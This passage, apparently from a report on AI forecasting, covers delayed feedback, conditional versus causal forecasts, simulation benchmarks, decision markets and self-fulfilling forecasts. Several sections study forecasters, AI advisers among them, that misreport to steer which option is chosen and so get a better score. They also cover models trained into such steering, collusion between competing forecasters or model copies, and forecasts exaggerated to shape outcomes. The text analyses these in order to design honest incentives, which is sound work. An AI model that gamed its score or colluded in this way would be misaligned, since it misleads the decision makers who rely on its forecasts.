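Delay creates a further problem when forecasters make many predictions before they get any feedback. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this problem mathematically in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run by learning from smaller ones, so each answer takes longer to reach their learner than the last.

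Their main example uses fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and see how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The honest forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 each time on the Brier score. A "gambler" always predicts heads with certainty, which loses either 0 or 1 each time. The table shows one possible run.

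| Coin | Number of forecasts | Result | Honest forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | Heads | 27.75 | 11 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Tails | 277.75 | 1,011 |

The gambler is wrong about three coins out of four but leads after the third. The newest coin always accounts for about nine-tenths of all the forecasts so far, so one lucky guess outweighs every earlier loss, and the lead keeps changing however long the game lasts.

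The usual measure of learning, regret, fails here. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the forecaster in the comparison who turns out to have done best. When each answer arrives before the next forecast, good learning methods can bring the average regret per forecast down towards zero. But if the comparison also includes a second gambler who always says tails, then after every coin one of the two gamblers has just been right and has an average loss of at most about 0.1. The honest forecaster's average loss is 0.25, so its average regret never falls below about 0.15, although no one could have made better forecasts. A learner could keep its regret low only by guessing every coin correctly.

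Giving less weight to later forecasts would fix this example, because each coin would then count about equally. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that this fix fails if the number of forecasts per coin grows faster still. Choosing weights that work in every case would amount to building in the answer from the start.

They propose an algorithm called EvOp that instead ignores most of the forecasts. It compares two forecasters only on a sparse sequence of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one was known, and only where the two clearly disagree. In the coin example this means one forecast per coin. After the four coins in the table, the honest forecaster has lost 1 and the gambler 3. Over 100 coins the honest forecaster would lose 25 and the gambler about 50, give or take 5, so the gambler would be very unlikely to do as well by luck.

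EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, and copies the forecaster with the best score. Because of a small handicap, rivals later in its list need stronger evidence in their favor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if one of the forecasters is optimal on some set of questions, EvOp's loss on those questions converges to that forecaster's loss. The proof requires that every answer the optimal forecaster predicts eventually arrives, and extinction would violate this condition. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the available forecasters are all good but none is optimal.

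Convergence can be very slow. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds on its speed weak "is an understatement". In the coin example, the forecasters have to make more than 1.1 billion predictions to collect ten usable comparisons.

This happens because the delays keep lengthening while forecasts about the same unknown accumulate. Delay alone would not cause it. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) covers milder cases. If a method's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, a constant delay of 24 rounds makes the guaranteed limit on regret only five times as large. If the delays are random and independent, with a finite average, the limit grows only by a logarithmic factor.

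AIRO's delays have an end date, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to it, but its unresolved forecasts accumulate in the same way. By the end of 2050, its weekly runs will have produced more than 1,200 sets of forecasts about whether AI causes a catastrophe by that date, and the same outcome will determine all their scores. A model that was lucky about that outcome would appear to have been right more than 1,200 times.

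Under EvOp's rule, three forecasts with a 24-year horizon would count before 2100, made in 2026, 2051 and 2075. Forecasts for the next 12 months could be compared every year, but at such low probabilities each comparison would provide almost no evidence. A year without catastrophe favours a forecast of 0.01% over one of 0.03% by 1.0002 to 1.

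## ForecastBench-Sim: scoring conditional and causal forecasts in a simulated world

Decision-makers often need forecasts about choices they may never make, like the one about the mask mandate, and a good answer to a slightly different question can mislead them. For example, in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, asked Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI models, imposed by US legislation before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion at 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't.

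The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, because the president and Congress were against it. It reasoned that if the pause did pass, some shock had probably changed their minds, and that a disaster is also likely in a world with such a shock. A policymaker might conclude from the forecasts that the pause would make a disaster about eight times as likely, but the model treated the pause passing as evidence of a shock rather than as a cause of disaster.

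Both answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of B among the worlds in which A happens, whatever caused A. The policymaker needs a causal forecast, which gives the probability of B if someone intervenes to make A happen, written P(B | do(A)).

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 possible futures contain a shock. The pause passes in 135 of those 500 and in 15 of the other 9,500, or 1.5% of all futures. The chance of a disaster is:

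| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 68% | 80% |
| No shock | 4% | 5% |

The pause lowers the risk in both rows. But 90% of the futures with a pause contain a shock, so the conditional forecast with a pause is 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 62%. Only 3.7% of the futures without a pause contain a shock, so the conditional forecast without a pause is about 8%. The causal forecasts use the same weights in both columns, 5% for a shock and 95% for no shock, and come to 7.2% with a pause and 8.75% without one. This calculation assumes that the shock comes before the decision and is the only common cause (confounder) of the pause and the disaster.

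A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't correct the confusion, because it rewards the conditional forecast. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) proves that if a model minimizes squared error on observed data, the difference between its forecasts for two branches equals the causal effect plus a bias. In the example, the causal effect is −1.6 percentage points and the bias is +55.4, so the forecasts differ by +53.8.

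### How organizers score conditional questions

An organizer can score a conditional forecast only if the condition occurs, and otherwise annuls the question. In a prediction market this means refunding everyone's money, which Alexander gives as one reason why markets have been slow to offer such questions. If A has probability a, and B has probability p when A happens, a forecaster who reports r has an expected Brier loss of

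a[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

This is still lowest at r = p, provided that the forecast doesn't influence whether A happens, as it does in a decision market.

However, the factor a weakens the incentive, because the 62% forecast would be scored in only about 1.5% of cases. A forecaster who believed 62% but reported 8% would add 0.0044 to their expected loss, compared with 0.29 if the pause were certain to pass. To collect 100 scores, an organizer would need about 6,700 questions with conditions this unlikely.

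The causal question would never receive a score. If the pause passed and a disaster followed, observers would know what happened in a world where earlier events had led to the pause, but not what would have happened in that same world without it.

### Editing a saved game

Researchers can return to an earlier point in a simulation and run the alternative, which they can't do with history. *Intelligence Value*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes an earlier use of this idea. The agency's FOCUS program tested methods of counterfactual forecasting by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

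*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) applied the idea to language models. The benchmark uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The researchers save each of 11 games at turn 60. A model then reads a report on the game so far, including tables of each civilization's treasury, territory and technologies, and forecasts events 30 to 210 turns ahead. The researchers can resolve the questions without any wait by continuing the game.

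ForecastBench-Sim includes 4,655 yes/no questions, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions have numerical answers, and the model gives five percentiles of its forecast for each. The scoring rule for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats the forecast as a yes/no forecast for every possible threshold and adds up the Brier losses. The researchers divide each score by a fixed range for the quantity, such as 40 for cities, so they can average scores across different units.

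For the nine models with complete results, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to a peak of 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at 210. At the longest horizon, the models did worse than always answering 50% would have. Their average error on numerical questions rose steadily, from 0.134 to 0.639. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, which suggests that they could read the reports but struggled to forecast from them.

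For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the edited game continue. The two interventions were switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same outcome before and after being told about the change. The gain is the first forecast's error minus the second's, both measured against the outcome in the edited game.

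The average gain was positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so knowing about the change brought the forecasts closer to the outcome. This doesn't show that the models could estimate the effect of the change, which is the difference between the edited and unedited games. Part of the gain may also come from simple arithmetic, since anyone who learns that a treasury has gained 500 gold should raise a forecast of its size.

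The researchers also ran a placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, to see whether an "if" clause alone changed its forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just the wording. But it responded badly, since its error with the switch to a republic was more than twice that of its unconditional forecasts.

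The researchers acknowledge that the June results are demonstrations. The game is a simplified world with fixed rules, and its rule-based opponents don't adapt as people would. The human comparison involved only ten people and 24 questions. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Each game continued only once after the save, so a few lucky battles could hide the effect of 500 gold.

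### A thousand continuations

Models may do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025 and found a significant gap, apparently because the models did not fully understand the concept of a conditional question. The institute does not appear to have published the test. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement.

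The best published evidence comes from a second *ForecastBench-Sim* paper, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), which appeared the same month. They tested 24 models, including several from 2026, and continued each saved simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 400 of the continuations, its true probability is about 40%. They could therefore score a forecast f against the true probability q with the excess Brier score, (f − q)². This removes most of the luck, so measuring a forecaster's errors takes far fewer questions than it would with single outcomes.

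Simulation also makes rare events easier to study. In a city-building simulation, Lee and colleagues selected 940 questions about events with true probabilities of at most 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation was expected, because the researchers chose the questions for their low probabilities and the models didn't know this. More capable models overestimated less.

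ForecastBench-Sim used Freeciv again to test conditional forecasts. A model forecast the probability of an event, then received one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that the Americans had lost at least three cities, and forecast the probability again. The correct answer for the second forecast was the event's frequency among the continuations in which that fact was true. The test had 400 pairs of events and facts, and each fact was true in at least 100 continuations.

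On average, learning the fact did not improve the models' forecasts. Their excess Brier score afterwards was 0.119, 0.002 worse than if they had kept their first forecasts, and only 7 of the 24 models improved. When a fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they moved them too far or not far enough.

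Adjusting a forecast in the right direction can make it worse if the starting point was wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and a fact lowers it to 45%. If a model lowers its forecast from 30% to 20%, the direction is right, but its excess score rises from 0.0225 to 0.0625. Poor starting points were a large part of the problem in Freeciv. A forecaster who knew each event's true unconditional probability and ignored the facts would have scored 0.015, far better than any model. The models did worst when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as a fact about lost cities and a question about the number of cities. On those questions, the new information raised their excess score by 0.053.

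These results don't show whether models are worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The excess Brier score was higher on a set of ordinary Freeciv questions, at 0.141, but the two sets contained different questions. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Among the most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 0.016 when given the facts, and Claude Fable got worse by 0.015.

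For causal forecasts, the November study used Starsim, a simulation of how diseases spread. Each of four regions has 5,000 people, and the model receives the disease's characteristics and the number of infections up to day 20. On day 21, some of the population receives a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The model forecasts how many more people will be infected by day 40 or day 60. In the region where the disease spreads most slowly, the median numbers were:

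| Share vaccinated | New infections by day 40 | New infections by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,669 | 2,824 |
| 25% | 863 | 1,383 |
| 50% | 388 | 494 |
| 90% | 55 | 55 |

The models' forecasts accounted for the vaccine. Of the 23 models with complete results, 22 scored better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccination forecasts, and more capable models were generally more accurate. But the score covers the whole forecast, so a model that forecasts the epidemic poorly gets a poor score even if it estimates the vaccine's effect correctly. Many models did forecast the epidemic poorly. With no vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a set of textbook equations that used only the numbers in the report.

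This test could not have caught a model that confuses conditional and causal forecasts, as in the example of the pause. Nothing inside the simulated region causes the vaccination, so learning that it happened reveals nothing about how the epidemic was already going, and the two forecasts are the same. A better test would use a change that civilizations sometimes make on their own and that researchers can also impose, such as the switch to a republic. Civilizations that switch on their own may already be stronger or weaker than the rest, so the two forecasts could differ. The June study imposed the switch but released no questions based on natural variation. The November study used natural events in Freeciv and interventions only in Starsim.

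It is also unclear how well success in a simulation predicts success at forecasting the real world. Models' overall scores in the November study had a correlation of 0.90 with their FutureEval scores but only 0.37 with their ForecastBench scores (95% interval −0.22 to 0.81). Alexander makes a narrower case for using Freeciv, arguing that real events are harder to forecast than a game, but the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting could be similar in both.

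### Causal forecasts without a replay

Outside a simulation, the most reliable way to make a conditional forecast causal is to choose the action at random. If a coin toss decided whether the pause took effect, 5% of futures would contain a shock either way. The conditional forecasts would then match the causal ones, at 7.2% and 8.75%, and an organizer could score the forecast for whichever branch the coin selected. This is feasible for a funder awarding small grants but not for a country deciding on a national law. Even if many countries agreed to take part, a trial would need about 4,800 of them in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7.2% and 8.75%.

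Forecasters can instead try to control for confounders. As Alexander explains, they can combine many conditional forecasts into a causal one by asking about each combination of background conditions separately. In the example, this means forecasting a disaster with and without a pause, first assuming a shock and then assuming none, and weighting the answers by the probability of a shock:

P(B | do(A)) = P(B | A, shock) × P(shock) + P(B | A, no shock) × P(no shock).

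Ten yes/no conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human team, but an AI forecaster would need only somewhat more computing to handle them. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but not of any studies of how well it works.

The method gives the wrong answer if the forecaster overlooks an important confounder. It can also fail if the list of confounders includes consequences of the action. For instance, a pause might prevent disasters by slowing AI progress, and comparing only futures with equal progress would hide that benefit. The method also doesn't make forecasts easier to check. In the example, the forecast for "a pause but no shock" gets 95% of the weight, but that combination occurs in only 15 of 10,000 futures.

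FutureSearch takes a less formal approach. Its forecasting tool offers ordinary conditional forecasts for events outside the user's control, and "decision forecasts" for choices that the user will make, as FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains. A decision forecast relies on four assumptions:

- A specific person is making the decision. With a committee, the forecaster starts reasoning about what would lead its members to agree.
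- The decision maker supplies the relevant context.
- The decision will happen soon. Otherwise, the forecaster has to consider how the world might change first.
- The decision is hard to reverse. If it isn't, "no" today may only mean "yes" next month.

The instructions tell the model to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker and will influence the choice. This should discourage reasoning like that in the pause example, because a decision that depends on the model's advice is not evidence of an outside shock. The model then forecasts the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. For example, a public grant might attract other funders, whereas an anonymous one would not. FutureSearch concludes that a donation has no single well-defined causal effect until the donor specifies such details.

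Grantmaking fits the four assumptions well because a funder already has the application, decides within the current funding round and can't easily take the money back. The legislative pause fits them badly because it depends on many people and a later Congress could repeal it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed that example.

FutureSearch describes the method as grounded in practice, not theory. It believes that decision forecasts work about as well as advice from a great human forecaster, but it bases this on reading the model's reasoning. The underlying forecaster's track record on resolved questions is evidence of general forecasting skill, but not that the extra instructions produce accurate causal forecasts, because a funder who awards a grant never finds out how the project would have done without it.

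## Decision markets: forecasts that choose the action they are scored on

A funder who asks how each of several grants would turn out will usually award the one with the best forecast, and can later check only that forecast. The forecaster can therefore influence which of its forecasts is scored. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which work this way by design. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the proposal in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). An organizer opens one prediction market for each option, and traders forecast what would happen if the decision maker took it. The decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, pays the traders in that market according to the outcome, and annuls the other markets.

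An AI adviser is in the same position when someone asks it to compare plans for a bakery and a café and then opens whichever looks better. Even an honest adviser might mistake correlation for cause, but one that tries to maximize its score also has an incentive to lie.

### Why a forecaster may prefer the worse option

Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. The forecaster knows this, and the decision maker takes whichever option has the higher forecast.

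| Forecasts | Option taken | Chance of success | Forecaster's expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

By understating A's chance of success, the forecaster cuts its expected loss by more than half, while the decision maker's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. Nobody tests the false forecast for A, because the decision maker chooses B. Option B fails about nine times in ten, as forecast, so a forecaster who did this repeatedly would look perfectly calibrated.

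Normally a forecaster can't change the term p(1 − p) in its expected Brier loss, but here it can choose between 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.1 × 0.9. The term is smallest for outcomes that are nearly certain, so the forecaster prefers predictable options, whether they are almost sure to succeed or fail.

In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), an intensive care unit must decide whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.16 if the unit gives the care and 0.09 if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming that the care would make death even more likely.

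In a market, traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so they prefer the option the market is most wrong about. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this truthfully, the company invests in wind and annuls the solar market, so the correction earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the trader considers the worse option, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 on Brier's original scale.

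### Why no ordinary scoring rule helps

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule, including the Brier score, gives a forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing two forecasters who agree about option A but disagree about option B. If a report makes the decision maker certain to choose A, both forecasters expect the same score from it, so neither can score higher by being right about B.

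A decision maker might ask only for the best option and an honest forecast for that option. Othman and Sandholm proved that this is also impossible with a symmetric rule, one that treats all outcomes alike. For a yes/no outcome, a strictly proper rule gives an honest forecaster an expected score that is a convex function of the probability of success. If the rule is also symmetric, the expected score is the same at 10% as at 90% and lowest at 50%, so it is higher at 10% than at 60%. The forecaster therefore expects to score better if the worse option is chosen. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the expected score is −0.67 for A (60%) and −0.33 for B (10%).

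Given these results, the decision maker has three ways to avoid the problem: by sometimes taking an option that looks worse, by using a rule that favours good outcomes, or by scoring several forecasters against each other.

### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues keep the full set of forecasts but give every option some chance of being taken. The decision maker then divides the score by the probability that the chosen option had of being taken.

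Say the decision maker takes the better-looking option with a probability of 90% and the other with a probability of 10%. Random choice alone is not enough. Without the division, the forecaster expects to lose 0.225 by being honest and 0.135 by reporting 5% for A. With the division, the honest forecaster's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

Reporting 5% for A raises the expected loss on A to 0.24 + 0.55², or 0.5425, and makes B the likelier choice:

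0.1 × (0.5425 / 0.1) + 0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) = 0.5425 + 0.09 = 0.6325.

In general, if the decision maker takes option a with probability π(a), and the forecaster expects a loss of L(a) on it, the total is

Σ π(a) × L(a) / π(a) = Σ L(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same loss as if the decision maker had tried every option. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the choice and does best by reporting honestly on each option separately. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will concentrate on the questions that are more likely to be marked unless the assistant gives the others proportionally more weight.

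They also prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper unless every option has a positive probability of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters don't need to know these probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero. The guarantee covers only the score for each forecast on its own, so a trader who forecasts several times may still profit by misleading others first and correcting them later.

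The decision maker can make a bad choice very unlikely, but the scores then become very noisy. The table shows this for an honest forecaster, whose average loss is 0.33 in every row.

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Standard deviation of loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.40 | 1.62 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.79 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 2.6 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 8.1 | 810 |

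A decision maker who takes the worse-looking option with 1% probability has a 37% chance of never taking it in 100 decisions. A model learning from its scores would then get no feedback on its forecasts for that option. Hudson likewise notes that training with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

Some options are also too bad to take even one time in a thousand. A hospital can't withhold vital care at random to keep its forecaster honest, and if the forecaster doubts that the hospital would do it, the incentive to report honestly disappears.

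Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated both kinds of decision rule. A decision maker picks one of two urns, hoping for one with two-thirds red balls rather than one-third. Simple learning programs draw balls and report how likely each urn is to be mostly red. When the decision maker chose randomly, with a 90% chance of taking the better-looking urn and a 10% chance of taking the other, and scores were weighted, groups of 3 to 15 programs learned to make nearly correct forecasts. However, the decision maker lost some reward by sometimes taking the worse-looking urn.

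When the decision maker always took the urn that looked better, some programs working alone learned to misreport. After drawing a red ball from one urn, they understated the other urn's chances, because their information could earn them a reward only if the decision maker picked the urn they had drawn from. Most programs still reported honestly, although misreporting earned a higher reward. In groups of three, the first program exaggerated both urns' chances and took most of the reward, but the others corrected its forecasts, and the final forecasts were accurate.

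Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that profitable lies are hard to learn through gradual adjustments. This offers limited reassurance about language models, because the programs they studied had only a dozen adjustable numbers and couldn't plan. Hudson notes that a model could also come to steer decisions by searching for the report with the best expected score, or because developers keep whichever models score best.

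### Paying for good advice

A simpler solution is to give the forecaster a share of the profits and ask which option to take. The forecaster then wants the same outcome as the decision maker, who can always follow the advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from some special cases, the only thing the decision maker can learn this way besides the recommendation is the expected value of the recommended option.

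Every rule that achieves this amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project, at prices that don't depend on the option. In one simple version, a forecaster who reports an expected value of m receives m shares for a total price of m²/2. Each share pays the value of the outcome, which in this example is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true expected value is v, the forecaster's expected profit is

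mv − m²/2,

which is highest at m = v, where it equals v²/2. Recommending A honestly earns 0.18 on average, and recommending B honestly earns 0.005. Exaggerating A's chances to 90% lowers the profit to 0.135. For yes/no outcomes, this is half the Brier reward that Chandak and colleagues used for open-ended questions.

The decision maker learns nothing reliable about the options the forecaster doesn't recommend. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster also has no strict incentive to describe the risks of the recommended option. Rewarding such details would bring back the preference for predictable options. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a good option that leads to one of several equally likely outcomes with a bad option that has one certain outcome. If the good option has ten possible outcomes, an honest forecaster would receive a Brier-type score of 0.1 for recommending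 it and 1 for recommending the bad one. The decision maker could instead ask a second forecaster, who has no say in the choice, to describe the risks of the recommended option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a decision maker with several advisers must not let any of them bet against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

The decision maker must also put a value on the outcome. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that an outcome may change their values or their ability to report them. The decision maker can wait and rate only the outcome that occurs, instead of valuing every possible outcome in advance. But the payment then becomes a form of hindsight approval, and the adviser gains from anything that raises the rating, even if it doesn't improve the outcome.

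### Advisers with a stake in the decision

An adviser may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to the score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case it will be in a banquet hall whose owner is related to the weather forecaster.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the chance of rain is at least 30%, and the forecaster believes it is 20%. Reporting 30% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so if a booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster on the same scale, the forecaster gains by lying. Boutilier's solution is to compensate the forecaster for the decision, here by paying 0.05 whenever the ceremony is held in the park. The forecaster then has no stake in the choice, and the scoring rule again rewards honest reporting.

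The mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain, but a small error in the mayor's estimate does limited harm. If the estimate is off by 0.01, the forecaster can profit from lying only when their real belief is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, where the choice of venue matters least. Boutilier proves general limits on how far such errors can lead an expert to misreport and how much the decision maker can lose.

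This doesn't solve the problem of decision markets, because the mayor can always score the forecast. Everyone will see whether it rains, no matter where the ceremony takes place.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method needs neither random choices nor a value for each outcome. At least two forecasters predict the result of every option, and each receives

the other forecasters' average loss − its own loss,

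counting only the option that the decision maker takes. The scores always add up to zero. Switching from A to B lowers every honest forecaster's expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.09, so nobody gains an advantage from the switch.

When forecasters disagree, the decision maker in Hudson's main version believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then takes the best option. This prevents a single forecaster from getting a good option rejected by understating its chances. The table shows the expected scores when the true chances are again 60% and 10%, and the forecasters are honest except where stated.

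| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Option taken | Score of forecaster 1 | Score of forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Gives A 5% | Honest | A | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Gives B 61% | Honest | B | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Gives A 5% | Gives A 5% | B | 0 | 0 |

The last row is not an equilibrium, because either forecaster could gain 0.30 by switching to the honest forecast. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all forecasters are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, but no strict incentive to be honest about them. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

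To apply the method to many options, the decision maker can split them into two groups, ask which group to choose from, and repeat with that group. Finding the best of 1,000 options takes about ten comparisons. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more than one option can choose at random among the acceptable ones, without risking a disastrous one.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, care only about their scores, and take one another's reports as given.

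### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker chose at random but favoured actions with better forecasts, whereas the theorem's rule is to always take the best. The training updates accounted for how each forecast would affect the choice, so the models had an incentive to steer it.

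Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive did. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive, because the training updates were almost the same.

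These experiments show that the incentive can work in training, but they involved no language models or real events. The training also treated the rival's forecast as fixed, so the models could not learn to cooperate.

### If the competitors cooperate or know different things

In the last row of the table, both forecasters lie and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. The scoring rule neither rewards nor penalizes collusion, so they can agree on the same false report if they have any other reason to prefer B or want to avoid the work of forecasting.

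Each could still gain 0.30 by breaking the agreement, but may keep it if they expect to meet again. If collusion gains each of them 0.02 per decision and one betrayal would end it, each does better by keeping the agreement once they expect at least 16 more decisions. Copies of one model might not need an agreement, because if each copy expects the other to reason as it does, it may not consider giving a different answer.

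In the 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers groups of forecasters who change their reports together and shows that their cooperation helps the decision maker. When the decision maker averages the forecasts instead of believing the best one, a single honest forecaster among three or more may be unable to save an option for which the others give falsely low forecasts. If all but one of them can act together, they can expose any remaining liar and score higher by doing so. But this result covers only groups that want higher scores. The scores of all the forecasters always add up to zero, so they can't deter the whole group if it wants something else.

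Adding an honest outsider penalizes collusion but doesn't always prevent it. The outsider can protect A from forecasts that understate its chances, because the decision maker believes the highest forecast for each option. For the same reason, one forecaster can force the choice of B by giving it 61%. The forecaster loses 0.26 by doing this, but would accept that loss with a large enough stake in B.

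The incentive to steer can also return when forecasters know different things. Suppose forecaster 1 knows the true chances, but forecaster 2 believes that A has a 50% chance and B a 55% chance. If both are honest, the decision maker takes A, and forecaster 1 gains 0.01. If forecaster 1 can predict forecaster 2's mistake, it does better by giving A only 50%. The decision maker then takes B because of forecaster 2's 55%, and forecaster 1 earns 0.20 for its honest forecast of 10% for B. As in the solar and wind problem, a forecaster profits most when the decision maker acts on someone else's error.

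Believing the most favourable forecast also leads to overestimates when honest forecasters make mistakes. If ten plans each have a 50% chance of success, and two forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest of their 20 forecasts will be about 69% on average. Averaging the two forecasts for each plan first lowers the highest to about 61%. Hudson proves that averaging also keeps two forecasters honest, but the proof assumes that both know the truth, and Hudson leaves relaxing that assumption to future research.

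## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

In a decision market, a forecast affects the outcome by influencing which option a decision maker picks. A published forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a newspaper's AI forecasts that a run on a bank is likely, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can have the opposite effect, by prompting restrictions that keep cases down. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues about machine-learning models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

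Direct evidence that published AI forecasts move markets is still scarce, but AI can change what people expect. Dataconomy (2025) describes an experiment that measured beliefs, not trades, in which executives estimated a share price one month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised their estimates by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2.20. The ChatGPT group's new estimates were less accurate than their original ones.

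People may also discount a forecast if they know it comes from a machine. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that 3,600 Americans were shown stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both, and preferred the human ones. Share prices do seem to react to people's public statements about AI, though these are different from forecasts made by an AI. The Nasdaq share index fell 147 points one Monday in September 2026 after executives of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

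### How a forecaster gains from its influence

Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecaster announces probability p. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after its own influence is counted.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A forecast of 0% leaves a 30% chance of a run, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 5 points to the true probability. The only fixed point is 60%. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is

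f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²,

where the first term measures how unpredictable the run is and the second how inaccurate the forecast is. Here the forecaster can change both terms, and the total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
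| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The best report is therefore 100%. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the forecaster's expected penalty, but it also makes a run more predictable, which reduces the penalty by 0.08. The logarithmic score leads to less exaggeration because its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. The best report is then about 82%, which makes the true probability 71%.

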